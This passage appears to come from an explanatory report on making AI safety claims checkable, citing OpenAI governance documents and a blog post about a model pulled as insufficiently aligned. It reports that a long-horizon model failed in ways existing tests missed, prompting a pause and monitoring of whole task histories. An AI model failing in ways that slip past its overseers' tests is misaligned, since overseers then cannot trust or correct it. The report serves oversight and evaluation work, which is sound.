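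OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its scope by two legal categories of harm, catastrophic risks under a US law on frontier AI and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. These categories help define what counts as a failure, but a failure probability would also need a unit of exposure and a population of uses.

Failures found during use can force a reassessment. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), during limited internal use a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole task histories and then restored limited access. A checkable claim would have stated in advance that such failures were grounds for a pause.

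In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's September guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement. The post also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body for AI safety by early 2027. This body could agree on common failure criteria and units of exposure, which would make the three companies' claims easier to compare.
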